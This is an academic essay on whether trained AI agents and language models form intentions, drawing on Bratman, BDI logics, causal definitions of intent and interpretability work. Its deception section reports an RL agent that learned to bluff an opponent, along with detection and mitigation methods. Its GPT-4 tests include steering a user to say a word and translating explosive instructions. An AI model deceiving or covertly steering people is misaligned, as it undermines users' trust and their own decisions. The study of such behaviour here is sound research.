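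One of the study's experiments tested something closer to a decision. The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the latest result had made it either happy or sad. It then had to repeat the choice or switch, replying with a single letter. Before it answered, words such as "repeat" were active in the happy case and words such as "switch" in the sad case, although the prompt mentioned both options. Swapping these patterns between the two cases reversed the model's choice in both. The swapped state therefore represents a strategy and helps cause the choice. But the model answered immediately, so it had no chance to keep to the strategy over time or to reconsider it.

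## What does an intention add to preferences and planning?

An agent could rank every outcome, predict what each of its actions will lead to, and always do whatever looks best at that moment. It would reach the cheese, take another corridor when somebody blocks the first, and stop going there when the cheese turns bad. If an agent can do all this without committing to anything, training may not favor agents that form intentions.

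### What the reductive view has to explain

Some philosophers think people are roughly like this agent. On Sinhababu's account, someone intends to go to the library if they want to go, believe that catching the noon bus would make getting there more likely, and would set off without further reasoning when they saw it was noon. The push towards an action is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the chance of satisfying it. The person takes the action with the strongest push, and no separate state of commitment is needed.

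The view then has to explain why people stick to their plans and don't make conflicting ones. Michael Ridge answers that an intention includes a further desire not to deliberate again unless new information comes up. Sinhababu objects that desires draw attention to their objects, so a person with this desire would keep watching their own mind for signs of deliberation. Sinhababu's simpler explanation is that people rarely reconsider anything without a prompt, including their beliefs, and that they avoid conflicting plans because of what they believe they will do. If Mike believes he will be in the library at noon, he won't plan to be at a concert then, just as he won't plan other things he believes he will be unable to do.

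This account also explains why commitment sometimes fails. Susie intends to leave her boyfriend tonight and knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, she learns nothing new, but seeing him strengthens one of her desires and she changes her mind.

But Mike's belief about noon plays much of the role Bratman gave to intentions. It lasts from morning to noon, excludes other options and lets him build further plans on it. An agent that recalculated the best action at every moment might have no such lasting belief. The reductive view is therefore more convincing as a theory of what human commitments consist of than as a reason to think people have none. Sinhababu accepts that engineers could build artificial agents whose intentions consist of something else. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the dispute hardly matters for designing such agents,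 because intentions and mere desires have different functions in them, whatever either consists of.

### The cost of thinking again

Bratman thinks agents need intentions mainly because deliberation takes time. Bratman and colleagues add that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its reasoning. Their example is a robot called Rosie, who sets out to fix a computer screen by replacing its picture tube. In one version, Rosie finds that somebody has simply turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is worthwhile, because turning the contrast up is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired and, after a complicated comparison of the two options, decides to repair it. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but Rosie would have done better overall to skip the comparison,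 fit the new tube and move on to the next job.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose an agent has a plan worth 10. Reconsidering costs 1, and one time in ten it turns up an option worth 12. On average, reconsidering gains 0.1 × (12 − 10) = 0.2, so an agent that reconsiders once ends up with 10 + 0.2 − 1 = 9.2, and one that sticks to its plan gets 10. If the agent reconsiders at five points along the way, with the same chance each time of finding the better option, it ends up with about 5.8. In general, reconsidering pays only if

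chance of finding something better × how much better it is > cost of reconsidering

Reconsidering becomes worthwhile if the loss from doing so is less than 0.2, if the better option turns up more than half the time, or if that option is worth more than 20. It also becomes worthwhile if the plan's value falls below 2, even with only a one-in-ten chance of finding something worth 12.

The agent could do better still with a quick check that takes almost no effort. Suppose the check always raises an alarm when a better option exists, but also raises a false alarm in one out of twenty cases when there is none. An agent that reconsiders only after an alarm does so 14.5 per cent of the time. It loses 0.145 on average to reconsidering and still gains the full 0.2. The override in Bratman and colleagues' design serves this purpose. They point out that it can't be perfect, because if it fired exactly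 when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could simply adopt the new option without deliberating.

Reward training could teach an agent to stick to its plans in this way. If the reward includes a penalty for reconsidering, the agent earns 10 when it keeps going and 9.2 on average when it stops to think, so the update rule makes it more likely to keep going. The agent never has to calculate whether reconsidering is worthwhile. Bratman likewise traces the stability of human intentions mostly to "general habits and propensities", which are reasonable if they have good results on the whole.

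Critics reply that a pattern of reasoning can bring good results overall and still recommend the wrong action in a particular case, and that it isn't clear why the overall results should make that action rational (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Bratman has since argued that consistent and coherent plans are also part of governing oneself, which has value of its own. For trained agents, the objection affects only whether we should call them rational. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward on average, so it could produce the habit whether or not the habit is rational in every case.

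A more serious difficulty is that many trained agents save no computation by sticking to a plan. The cheese agent's network does the same amount of arithmetic before every move, whether or not the result agrees with its previous move, so training wouldn't favor sticking to a route as a way to save effort. Cariani quotes Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who built an early version of Bratman's design, as conceding that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. The argument that intentions save effort still applies to agents that can spend more or less time thinking, such as a language model that writes out its reasoning while a deadline approaches.

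### Choosing between equals

Bratman's other reply is that an agent faced with two equally good options still has to settle on one, even if thinking took no time or effort. He originally raised this point against Davidson's later theory, on which an intention is an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. If "desirable" means "better than the alternatives", nobody could choose between two identical bales of hay. If it means "no worse than the alternatives", a person could intend to take each of two incompatible options, since each is no worse than the other. Ranking the options by strength of desire runs into the same problem.

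A simple agent can act when two options are equally good without first settling on one. An agent that always goes to the nearest cheese might start five squares from each of two pieces. If it steps left at random, the left-hand piece is now four squares away and the other six, so it keeps going left. Eugene Chislenko defends Davidson in a similar way, suggesting that a person can drift until one option stands out.

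Drifting doesn't work when the options are too different to compare precisely, because a small advantage may not settle the choice. Someone torn between two careers, for example, may remain torn after one of them offers slightly more pay. Drifting also fails when choosing changes nothing outside the agent. Suppose an agent can collect a parcel from either of two equally good depots and needs several rounds of computation to work out a route. If it picks a depot at random in every round, it may plan half a route to each. Even with plenty of time, it has to remember which depot it chose in order to finish the plan, because its preferences and predictions give it no reason to favour that depot.

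### Bold and cautious agents

Pollack and Ringuette tested Bratman's design in Tileworld, a grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by pushing tiles into them. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent only has to reach a hole. They compared *cautious* agents, which reconsidered at every clock tick, with *bold* agents, which reconsidered only after finishing what they were doing. Other agents reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks.

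The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. The calculation above predicts this, since in a fast-changing world it is more likely that a better hole has appeared or that the one the agent is heading for has gone. The experimenters set each agent's strategy in advance, so the results show when commitment earns more points, but they don't show that an agent would learn to commit.

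An agent that reconsiders at fixed intervals ignores what has actually happened. Pollack and Ringuette's own agents reconsidered when a new hole was worth more than the current one by at least a set margin:

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

With v set at 5, an agent heading for a hole worth 10 ignores a new one worth 12 but stops to consider one worth 20. In a later design by Martijn Schut and colleagues, the agent divides the average distance to any square by the number of new holes, and reconsiders if the chosen hole is farther away than the result. If the chosen hole is 3 squares away and the average distance is 8, the agent carries on when two holes have appeared (8/2 = 4) but reconsiders when four have (8/4 = 2).

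Cariani objects that both rules are too closely tied to one game. An agent that needs only a few more points to reach a target should notice a small hole beside it, but an agent following a rule that compares points will ignore that hole. Comparing the full value of every option would solve this problem, but it would take about as much effort as deliberating. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an alternative stands out in some respect that it can check with almost no effort, such as price or distance. This resembles the quick glance in the earlier example, and an agent could in principle learn from experience which respects are worth checking.

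### How a trained agent could hold a commitment

A network that receives only the current view of the maze and retains nothing between moves can't stay committed to the left-hand cheese, because the same view always produces the same probabilities, whatever the agent chose earlier. To stay committed, the agent needs some way to retain its earlier choice.

An intention might add an internal state that lasts across moves. The Sokoban network stores its planned routes in such a state, and it solved far fewer puzzles when researchers erased them. Training can therefore produce a network that settles on a plan, keeps it from move to move and depends on it. These experiments don't establish that the plan resists change, because a network might store its plan only to avoid recomputing it, and drop it as soon as another route looks slightly better.

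Reinforcement learning also has *options*, courses of action that last several steps. An option has three parts: the situations in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the chance of stopping in each situation. An agent might start the option "go to the left-hand cheese" at a junction and stop when it gets there or when the cheese disappears. Until then, it follows the option's policy without comparing the two pieces of cheese. The choice controls what the agent does over several steps, and the stopping rule determines how easily it gives up.

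Whether training would produce lasting options again depends on whether there is a penalty for reconsidering. If an agent can compare continuing with switching without a penalty, and its estimates are accurate, checking at every step can't make it do worse on average, so training gives long options no advantage. If the training program deducts some reward each time the agent makes a new choice, longer options can yield more reward. But an option isn't automatically an intention. A fixed routine that always runs to the end could be an option even if the agent ignored it when planning anything else.

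The third possibility is a written plan. A language agent can write "collect the parcel from the northern depot", read the note at every later turn and work out the remaining steps from it. The note persists even though the network's parameters don't change. But the agent may ignore the note or drift away from it during a long task, so finding a plan in its memory isn't enough to show that it is committed to the plan.

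In traditional belief-desire-intention agents, programmers build in a store for intentions and usually write the plans themselves. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey attempts to replace parts of this design with learned components. They worry that many developers of language-model agents now treat beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary, a trend they call "eliminativism". An agent designed without a store for intentions may still have them, but researchers have to look for them.

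### Intentions and optimal policies

If an agent had a complete list of the best action for every situation, it would never need to deliberate. Such a list is an optimal policy. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, calculated how long it would be for the simpler version of Tileworld. On a grid n squares wide, the agent can be on any of n² squares and each square may or may not contain a hole, so

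number of situations = n² × 2^(n²)

A grid 4 squares wide has about a million situations, one 5 squares wide has 839 million, and one 7 squares wide has more than 10¹⁶. The researchers could calculate the best policy directly only for grids up to about 4 or 5 squares wide.

The approximations for larger grids included one that used only the three nearest holes and another that combined the solutions for four small grids into a window that moved with the agent. On a grid 7 squares wide, the best approximation beat an agent that chose one hole at a time and planned a route to it, even when planning took that agent no time. On a grid 20 squares wide, the one-hole agent did much better than the approximations when holes came and went slowly, and it never did worse.

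This supports Bratman's claim that aiming at one thing at a time helps when nobody can calculate the best action for every situation. It is weaker evidence for the value of sticking to an aim. In the larger world, the agent with the moving window could see only three squares in each direction, while its rival could see the whole grid, so the rival may have won because it saw more rather than because it was more committed. Simari and Parsons also call their approximations crude and their work preliminary.

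Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, then worked out how to translate between the two kinds of agent. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a problem that a policy solves.) To get an intention from a policy, they follow the policy's actions from the agent's current state, assuming each has its most likely result, until they reach a state more valuable than those around it. That state is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the plan. To get a policy from a plan, they assign rising values, such as 1, 2 and 3, to the steps along the route and use a standard algorithm to spread these values to the other states, so that an agent that strays from the route will find its way back.

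They also prove that an agent that always picks the best intention, and then the best plan for it, acts exactly as an optimal policy would, as long as both break ties in the same way. Having intentions therefore doesn't by itself make an agent suboptimal. But to pick the best intention, the agent must already know how likely each one is to succeed and what resources it would take, which agents of this type normally work out only after choosing.

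Describing an intention as a policy can leave out the agent's commitment. Suppose two identical agents stand on the same square of a maze, midway between two pieces of cheese, and one has settled on the left piece and the other on the right. They will move in different directions, but a policy that depends only on the state of the maze prescribes the same action for both, so it can't describe them both. Simari and Parsons note that a policy derived from an agent's plans is a "snapshot" that may no longer be valid if the agent changes its intention. A policy can describe both agents if it also depends on what each has settled on, but then it includes the intention instead of replacing it.

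### Are ends and means chosen together?

The 2026 conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* uses reinforcement learning to argue more directly against Bratman's account. It attributes to Bratman the claims that forming an intention comes before planning and stops deliberation, and that it shifts the agent's thinking from ends to means. It opposes both claims by defining planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment.

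Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people make two choices in a row. Suppose the left door leads to room A 70 per cent of the time and to room B otherwise, while the right door has the reverse odds. A lever in room A gives a reward of 10, and one in room B gives 2. The left door is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the right door 4.4. Swapping the rewards also swaps the doors' values, so someone who plans with a model will switch to the right door. People's first choices often reflect what they know about the second stage.

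In such a simulation, the person works out what each door is worth by imagining the steps that follow. According to the abstract, planning *is* deliberation, so an intention can't end deliberation before planning begins. The simulation also includes the means. Someone deciding whether to get a drink may also simulate reaching for it, with the detailed arm movements grouped into options, and so choose the end and the means at the same time.

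This is a good objection to any theory in which people choose an end before thinking about how to achieve it. Simari and Parsons identified the same weakness in agents that pick an intention before assessing the means. But Bratman's theory doesn't require that order. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, one component proposes means and another weighs them, so the agent considers means before it intends to use any of them. An intention leads to reasoning about the means that are *still open*. The traveller who decides to fly home on Sunday may well have thought about flights and fares first, but he hasn't simulated how he will lift his suitcase into the cab. Bratman's later paper *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) also describes plans as partial, settling some questions about the future and so raising problems about means.

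The abstract also doesn't explain what happens after the simulation stops. The person has to act on some result, and can then either keep to it or run the simulation again. An account of how people reach a decision doesn't determine which they will do. The experiments with two choices don't settle this either, because an agent that commits after simulating and one that simulates again at every step can make the same first choice.

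Bratman's view can therefore accommodate most of the critique by treating simulation as how people form many of their intentions. *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* combines the two in a similar way. Its agent has a planner that can stop at any time and return its best plan so far, and a component that deals with the limits on the agent's resources. Boella argues that the interaction between them helps to explain Bratman's notion of intention. But Bratman has to give up any suggestion that all agents need intentions. If an agent can simulate everything that matters before each move without using time or other resources, and never has to remember which of several equally good options it chose, the abstract's account of planning may be all we need.

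### Telling a commitment from a stable preference

An agent that always carries on to the left-hand cheese may be committed to it, or may simply like it better. To find out which, we can let the agent start towards one of two equally good pieces, then put it back at the starting point without erasing its internal state. Everything outside the agent is now as it was before, so we can compare

P(goes left, having started left) with P(goes left, having started right)

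If the agent has a stable preference for the left-hand piece, both probabilities are high. If it has neither a preference nor a commitment, both are about a half. If it is committed to whichever piece it set out for, the first probability is high and the second is low.

The two probabilities could also differ because of momentum, a tendency to keep moving in the same direction. To rule this out, we can block the first corridor so that the agent has to turn round to reach the piece of cheese it chose. A committed agent will take the longer way to the same piece if the detour is small, whereas an agent driven by momentum would keep going in the old direction. Choosing a piece might also have made the agent like it more. That preference should still affect its choices in a new maze after it has finished the task, whereas a commitment to get that piece ends once the agent has eaten it.

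## Can intention be defined precisely enough to test?

We can test whether an agent sticks to a choice by putting it back at its starting point, but only if we already know what its options were. A test that works for any system needs an exact definition of intention. Computer scientists have proposed several, some based on an agent's beliefs and choices, some on its reasons for acting, and some on statistical patterns in its behaviour.

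### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, turned Bratman's account into a logic. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, explain how it works. An agent believes whatever is true in every course of events it considers possible. It chooses whatever is true in every course of events it has selected from among these. It then has a *persistent goal* p if:

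- in every course of events it has chosen, p is false now and comes true later;
- it believes that p is false now;
- it won't give up this choice until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Intending an outcome is defined similarly. The belief condition excludes cases like one from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man sets out to kill his uncle, gets so agitated that he loses control of his car, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He did not carry out his intention, because he didn't believe beforehand that what he was about to do would kill his uncle.

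The logic reproduces much of what Bratman said about intentions. An agent can't intend to do one thing and then another if it believes the first rules out the second. An agent whose attempt fails keeps its goal as long as it thinks success is possible. The third condition also distinguishes between the two agents that set off towards the left-hand cheese, since only one of them gives up its choice when the other piece moves slightly nearer. But the condition is stricter than Bratman's account, because the committed agent would have to carry on even if the other piece were one square away and its own were fifty squares away. Cohen and Levesque partly avoid this by letting an agent hold a goal relative to some other belief or goal, and drop it when that other belief or goal changes.

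An exact definition also makes mistakes easier to find. Munindar Singh pointed out that under this definition, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe it hasn't just done that thing. Creel and colleagues reply that a lumberjack intends each chop to make a deeper cut than the last, and they rewrite the definition so that every intended action has an expected outcome. Singh also objected that an agent with two intentions would need to know in advance how to interleave all the steps. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, a commitment without a complete plan, from a strong one, which includes a plan the agent believes will work.

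*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) presents a rival logic in which intention can't be reduced to belief and desire. Both logics are difficult to apply to a trained network. The programmer of a traditional belief-desire-intention agent writes its beliefs and goals as formulas, but a network has only activations, and nobody knows how to read from them every future the network represents as possible. In such logics, an agent also believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real system does. The third condition concerns what *would* make the agent give up, so watching it walk to the left-hand cheese tells us little if it met nothing on the way that might have drawn it elsewhere.

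### Removing the reason to act

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed that, roughly, someone who acts intends an outcome if they wouldn't have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refined this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and applied it to trained systems.

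A *causal influence model* is a diagram of the agent's situation in which arrows run from causes to effects. It contains the agent's decision, chance variables, and utilities, which measure how good the result is for the agent. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. Every variable except the decision has a rule that determines its value from its causes and from random background conditions. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to these background conditions. The setting and the agent's policy together determine everything that happens in the model.

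Suppose an agent can press a button that opens a door and sounds an alarm. The open door has a value of 10 to the agent, the noise has a value of -2, and pressing the button has a value of -1.

| What we guarantee | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 |
| The door is open | 7 | 10 |
| The alarm sounds | 7 | −2 |
| Both | 7 | 8 |

Normally the agent presses the button, which opens the door and sounds the alarm. If we prop the door open, the agent has no reason to press, so it intended to open the door. If we set off the alarm ourselves, it still presses, so the alarm was a side effect, even though the agent knew it would sound. If we do both, the agent also stops pressing, but propping the door open was enough by itself, so this doesn't make the alarm intended. Some legal definitions count the alarm as *indirectly* intended because it was almost certain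 to sound, but Ward and colleagues leave out this kind of intent.

The agent can intend the means as well as the end. Suppose it cares only about the cheese, which rolls out when the door opens. It would have no reason to press if either the cheese or the open door were guaranteed, so it intended both. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility.

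The definition has to consider sets of outcomes, because guaranteeing a single outcome may not remove an agent's reason to act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella. If each death is worth 50 to him and the risk of prison is worth −10, planting the bomb is worth 90. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant it. The same is true of Sibella. He would lose his reason only if both were going to die anyway, since doing nothing would then be worth 100. The definition uses the smallest sets that remove the reason, to exclude side effects.

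The definition also has to exclude luck. Suppose that on one day in five the wind has already opened the door, but the agent can't see this and presses anyway. On those days it doesn't intentionally cause the door to be open. Ward and colleagues deal with this by guaranteeing an outcome only in certain settings, again using the smallest sets that work.

In full, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if:

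1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O. Each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and for every variable in O, that set includes e.
2. For at least one alternative policy π′ from a chosen reference set,

   expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, if each variable in Y, in its own settings, takes the value it would have had under π

3. Condition 2 no longer holds if we use a smaller Y or a smaller set of settings for any variable in it.

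The reference set can change the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man choosing between a job that will impress his girlfriend, an equally well-paid job that will please his parents, and no job. The pay is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, while working itself is worth -1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 in total. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because getting only one of these without working would be worth less than 7. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money anyway. People's explanations depend on the alternatives in much the same way, so this isn't a fatal flaw, but we can't list an agent's intentions until we have decided what else it might have done.

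### Tests on CoinRun agents and GPT-4

Researchers can rarely read a trained system's utilities or its causal model of the world, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the definition. In this version, condition 2 requires only that the agent changes its policy when we guarantee the outcomes. They prove that the two versions are equivalent if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and abandons its original policy only when it gains by doing so.

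They first apply this version to the CoinRun agents, treating a coin placed directly in front of an agent as a guaranteed coin. By this test, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the behavior of the agents that ran past it, but the agents trained with coins in varied places did intend to get it. Earlier researchers used the same evidence to identify the agents' goals, so it adds nothing about commitment.

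Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another test, GPT-4 was given the goal of making the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, then "banana".

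These are single exchanges, and almost any change to a prompt can change a language model's answer. A better experiment would repeat each exchange many times and compare the sentence about the ambulance with an equally long sentence that contains no guarantee.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. In that case it was like Chisholm's driver, who didn't know who the pedestrian was. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish between these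 explanations without independent evidence of what GPT-4 believed.

A similar problem arises even when we know everything about the agent. Suppose the alarm also brings a guard with food to a post across the room. The food is worth 12 to the agent if it is waiting there, but it can't both wait there and press the button. Nobody else will sound the alarm, so waiting would bring no food, and the agent presses the button. If we guarantee the alarm, waiting at the post is worth 12 − 2 = 10, which is more than the 7 it gets by pressing. Under the definition, the agent therefore intended to sound the alarm. But it pressed the button to open the door, and guaranteeing the alarm doesn't weaken that reason; it only makes waiting at the post more attractive. We could avoid this result by leaving the guard post out of the reference set, but then the result would depend largely on which reference set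 we chose.

### Deception

A definition of intention is also useful for defining lying and deception. Philosophers traditionally define lying as involving an intention to deceive, but some researchers who study lying in language models have left intention out of their definition because nobody had clearly defined it for such models. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition in which one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it.

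In their example, a player is strong nine times out of ten and must either defend or retreat. An opponent sees this move but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only if the player is weak. Avoiding an attack is worth 2 to the player. Defending when strong, or retreating when weak, is worth another 1. If the opponent attacks whenever the player retreats, the averages are:

- always defending: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9
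- retreating when weak: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8
- retreating when weak, with no attack guaranteed: 3

The player does best by always defending. But if it were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would prefer the honest policy, so it intends to prevent an attack. When the player is weak but defends, the opponent behaves as it would if it had seen that the player was strong, and would have behaved differently if it had seen that the player was weak. Sahbane and colleagues count this as a false belief that the player is strong. The player doesn't share that belief, so it deceives the opponent.

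Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent on this game, and it learned to bluff. They prevented the bluffing by removing the influence of the agent's move on the opponent during training. But in a second game, where an agent could earn reward only by influencing another player's bet, the same method left the agent unable to learn anything. Checking each candidate policy for deception and rejecting the deceptive ones worked in both games. However, the check covers every possible setting, so it may be impractical for larger problems.

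A deceiver ordinarily intends the other person to have a *false belief*. The formal definition requires only that the deceiver intends the other's *decision*, so it could count a case as deception even if the false belief was a side effect. Any mistake in the test for intention would also carry over to this definition.

### Reasons without commitment

A thermostat passes the behavioural test for intending to warm a room, because it stops heating if another heater guarantees that the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition may cover a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. But an agent could be perfectly rational and still have no commitments. Both agents that set off towards the left-hand cheese would stop if somebody guaranteed them that piece, so both pass the test, even though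 one of them turns round as soon as the other piece is slightly nearer.

Ward and colleagues claim that their definition captures commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy commits to future decisions. This sense of commitment is too weak. "Always go to whichever piece is nearer" is a policy, and an agent can follow it without ever settling on a piece. Elsewhere they distinguish the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they are defining, from an intention for the future. That describes their definition better. The definition identifies an agent's reasons, much as Davidson's early theory did, and leaves open whether the agent would stick to its plan.

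In Bratman's example of two video games, the player would also have no reason to play if a hit were guaranteed on whichever target they would have hit. By the causal definition, the player therefore intends to hit target 1 in the settings where the first shot succeeds, and target 2 in the settings where the second does. Bratman agrees about which hits are intentional, but concludes that the player intends to hit neither target. The causal definition differs because it doesn't require intentions to be consistent.

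### Five statistical signs

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, try to avoid any assumptions about an agent's beliefs and goals. They ask how an intentional action relates to the agent's surroundings and past actions, instead of asking Anscombe's question "Why?". They take five features from neuroscience and give each a measure from information theory. Information theory expresses uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

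| Feature | What the measure records | Value in intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Uncertainty about the next action, given current events | High |
| Control | How far events made the chosen action less likely | Several such events |
| Memory | What past actions reveal about the next one | High |
| Endogeny | What any single event reveals about the next action, given the last one | Near zero |
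| Complexity | What events reveal together but not separately | High |

Conflict means that the agent has real alternatives. Memory means that it can remember what it planned to do, and so can stay committed to the plan over time. Endogeny means that the action comes from the agent and is not a reaction to one stimulus. Complexity means that the action depends on the situation as a whole. For example, suppose an agent presses a button only when exactly one of two lights is on, and each light is independently on half the time at random. Neither light alone helps us predict whether the agent will press the button, but the two together determine whether it will.

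Control stands for resisting distraction, and the measure adds up the negative values of

log₂ [P(action, given the event) / P(action)]

with the sign reversed. Suppose a commuter keeps walking 90 per cent of the time, but only 45 per cent of the time when there is money on the pavement. If the commuter sees money and keeps walking, the score is −log₂(0.45 / 0.9), or 1 bit.

Pandžić and colleagues stress that no single feature is sufficient for intentional action. An agent that rolls dice, for instance, has plenty of conflict but no control. They treat intentional action as a matter of degree and predict that model-based agents will score higher than model-free ones on control, memory, endogeny and complexity. They haven't tested this yet, and some of the measures don't seem to fit the features they are meant to measure.

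The control measure gives a commuter who *never* stops for money a score of 0, because the money doesn't change the probability of walking on. Only someone who is sometimes distracted can score for resisting, although perfect resistance looks more like commitment. Similarly, a random agent meets the condition for endogeny perfectly, because no event gives any information about its next action, yet Pandžić and colleagues predict that it will have little endogeny. Conflict and complexity also limit each other. If an agent has two possible actions and we use the same events for both measures, the two scores can't add up to more than 1 bit. The agent with the two lights scores 1 for complexity and so 0 for conflict.

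A high memory score is closer to evidence of commitment, but an agent that mechanically alternates between left and right also scores high. All the measures except control describe an agent's behaviour as a whole, so they can't distinguish an intended action from an accidental one.

The measures also do little to identify what an agent intends. Suppose two agents press the button on exactly the same occasions, one to open the door and the other to sound the alarm. They will score the same on all five measures. To find out which agent wants the door open, we would have to prop it open and see which one stops pressing.

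## Do language models have states that work as intentions?

The formal tests of intention look at what an agent does when something in its situation changes. The philosopher Iwan Williams instead examines the states inside a language model. In the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams checks these states for five features that philosophers associate with intentions. Williams explains the features in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*: an intention directs behaviour, can concern the next second or the next decade, can be detailed or vague, commits the person who has it, and shapes their further planning.

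Williams considers two kinds of state that researchers have already found. Function vectors make a model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Output features* make it more likely to write a particular word, such as the rhyme at the end of a couplet. Williams doesn't expect a clean yes or no for either, and in the abstract on PhilPeople calls the result mixed:

| Mark | Function vectors | Output features |
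|---|---|---|
| Directing behaviour | Yes, with doubts about function | Yes, with doubts about function |
| Reach into the future | Fairly strong case | Fairly strong case |
| Degrees of abstraction | Fairly strong case | Fairly strong case |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Role in planning | Little studied | Fairly strong case |

Friedman and Duede criticise a stricter version of this method, in which researchers list the functions of belief, desire and intention and then name an internal state after whichever list it fits. They doubt that the usual experiments on internal states can support this. Williams's version is more flexible, since a state can have some marks and lack others, but the same doubt applies. Most of the evidence comes from word puzzles and couplets, which are too short to show whether a state lasts.

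### Directing behaviour

Both kinds of state change what a model writes when researchers insert them. Williams has two doubts about whether this is enough.

One doubt concerns history, because on some theories a state's function depends on its history. In the first stage of training, a language model only learns to predict the next word of existing texts. Training may therefore have favoured a function vector because it improved predictions, in which case its power to direct what the model writes is a side effect. There is a stronger case that a model also trained on its own answers has states whose function is to direct what it writes. Williams concludes that the answer may differ from model to model. But this doubt matters little for predicting what a model will do, because training history can be a poor guide to behaviour, as it was to where the CoinRun agents would run.

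The other doubt is that while a model is processing the prompt, a function vector may only represent the task, because the model isn't producing any output yet. The same state might then direct the model once it starts writing.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that a model can represent something without that representation directing its output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for that word in the model's activations was stronger than when they told it *not* to think about the word. But by the final layer the pattern had faded to its normal level, so it had almost no effect on the text.

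### Reach and abstraction

Intentions vary in timing and detail. Someone can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job has left open which job, when, and how to get it. Williams thinks both candidates show some of this range. "Give the opposite" leaves open which word the model will write, while a feature for "rabbit" specifies the exact word and can be active many words before the model writes it.

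The states in Williams's examples still reach only a short way ahead, at most one line of verse. Human intentions tend to become vaguer the further ahead they reach, because a thirty-year-old can't settle the details of retirement. In the models, abstraction and looking ahead mostly do not occur together. The function vector is abstract but usually takes effect at once, and the "rabbit" feature looks ahead but is fully specific from the start. A feature for "something that rhymes with *grab it*" comes closest to having both properties, since it is active in advance and leaves the word open.

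### Settling on one option

Williams divides commitment into two parts: settling on one of several competing options, and then resisting reconsideration.

The couplet experiments don't show this kind of settling. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and Williams says that both seem to influence what follows. The model's final output is a set of probabilities from which the program draws a word at random, so the poem might end with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with another rhyme in the other three. Williams concludes that these features *bias* the model towards an ending without committing it to one. This may be a lasting difference between people and such networks, which keep many features active at once because a bias is good enough for the task. Williams allows that researchers may find a further state that settles which ending the model will use.

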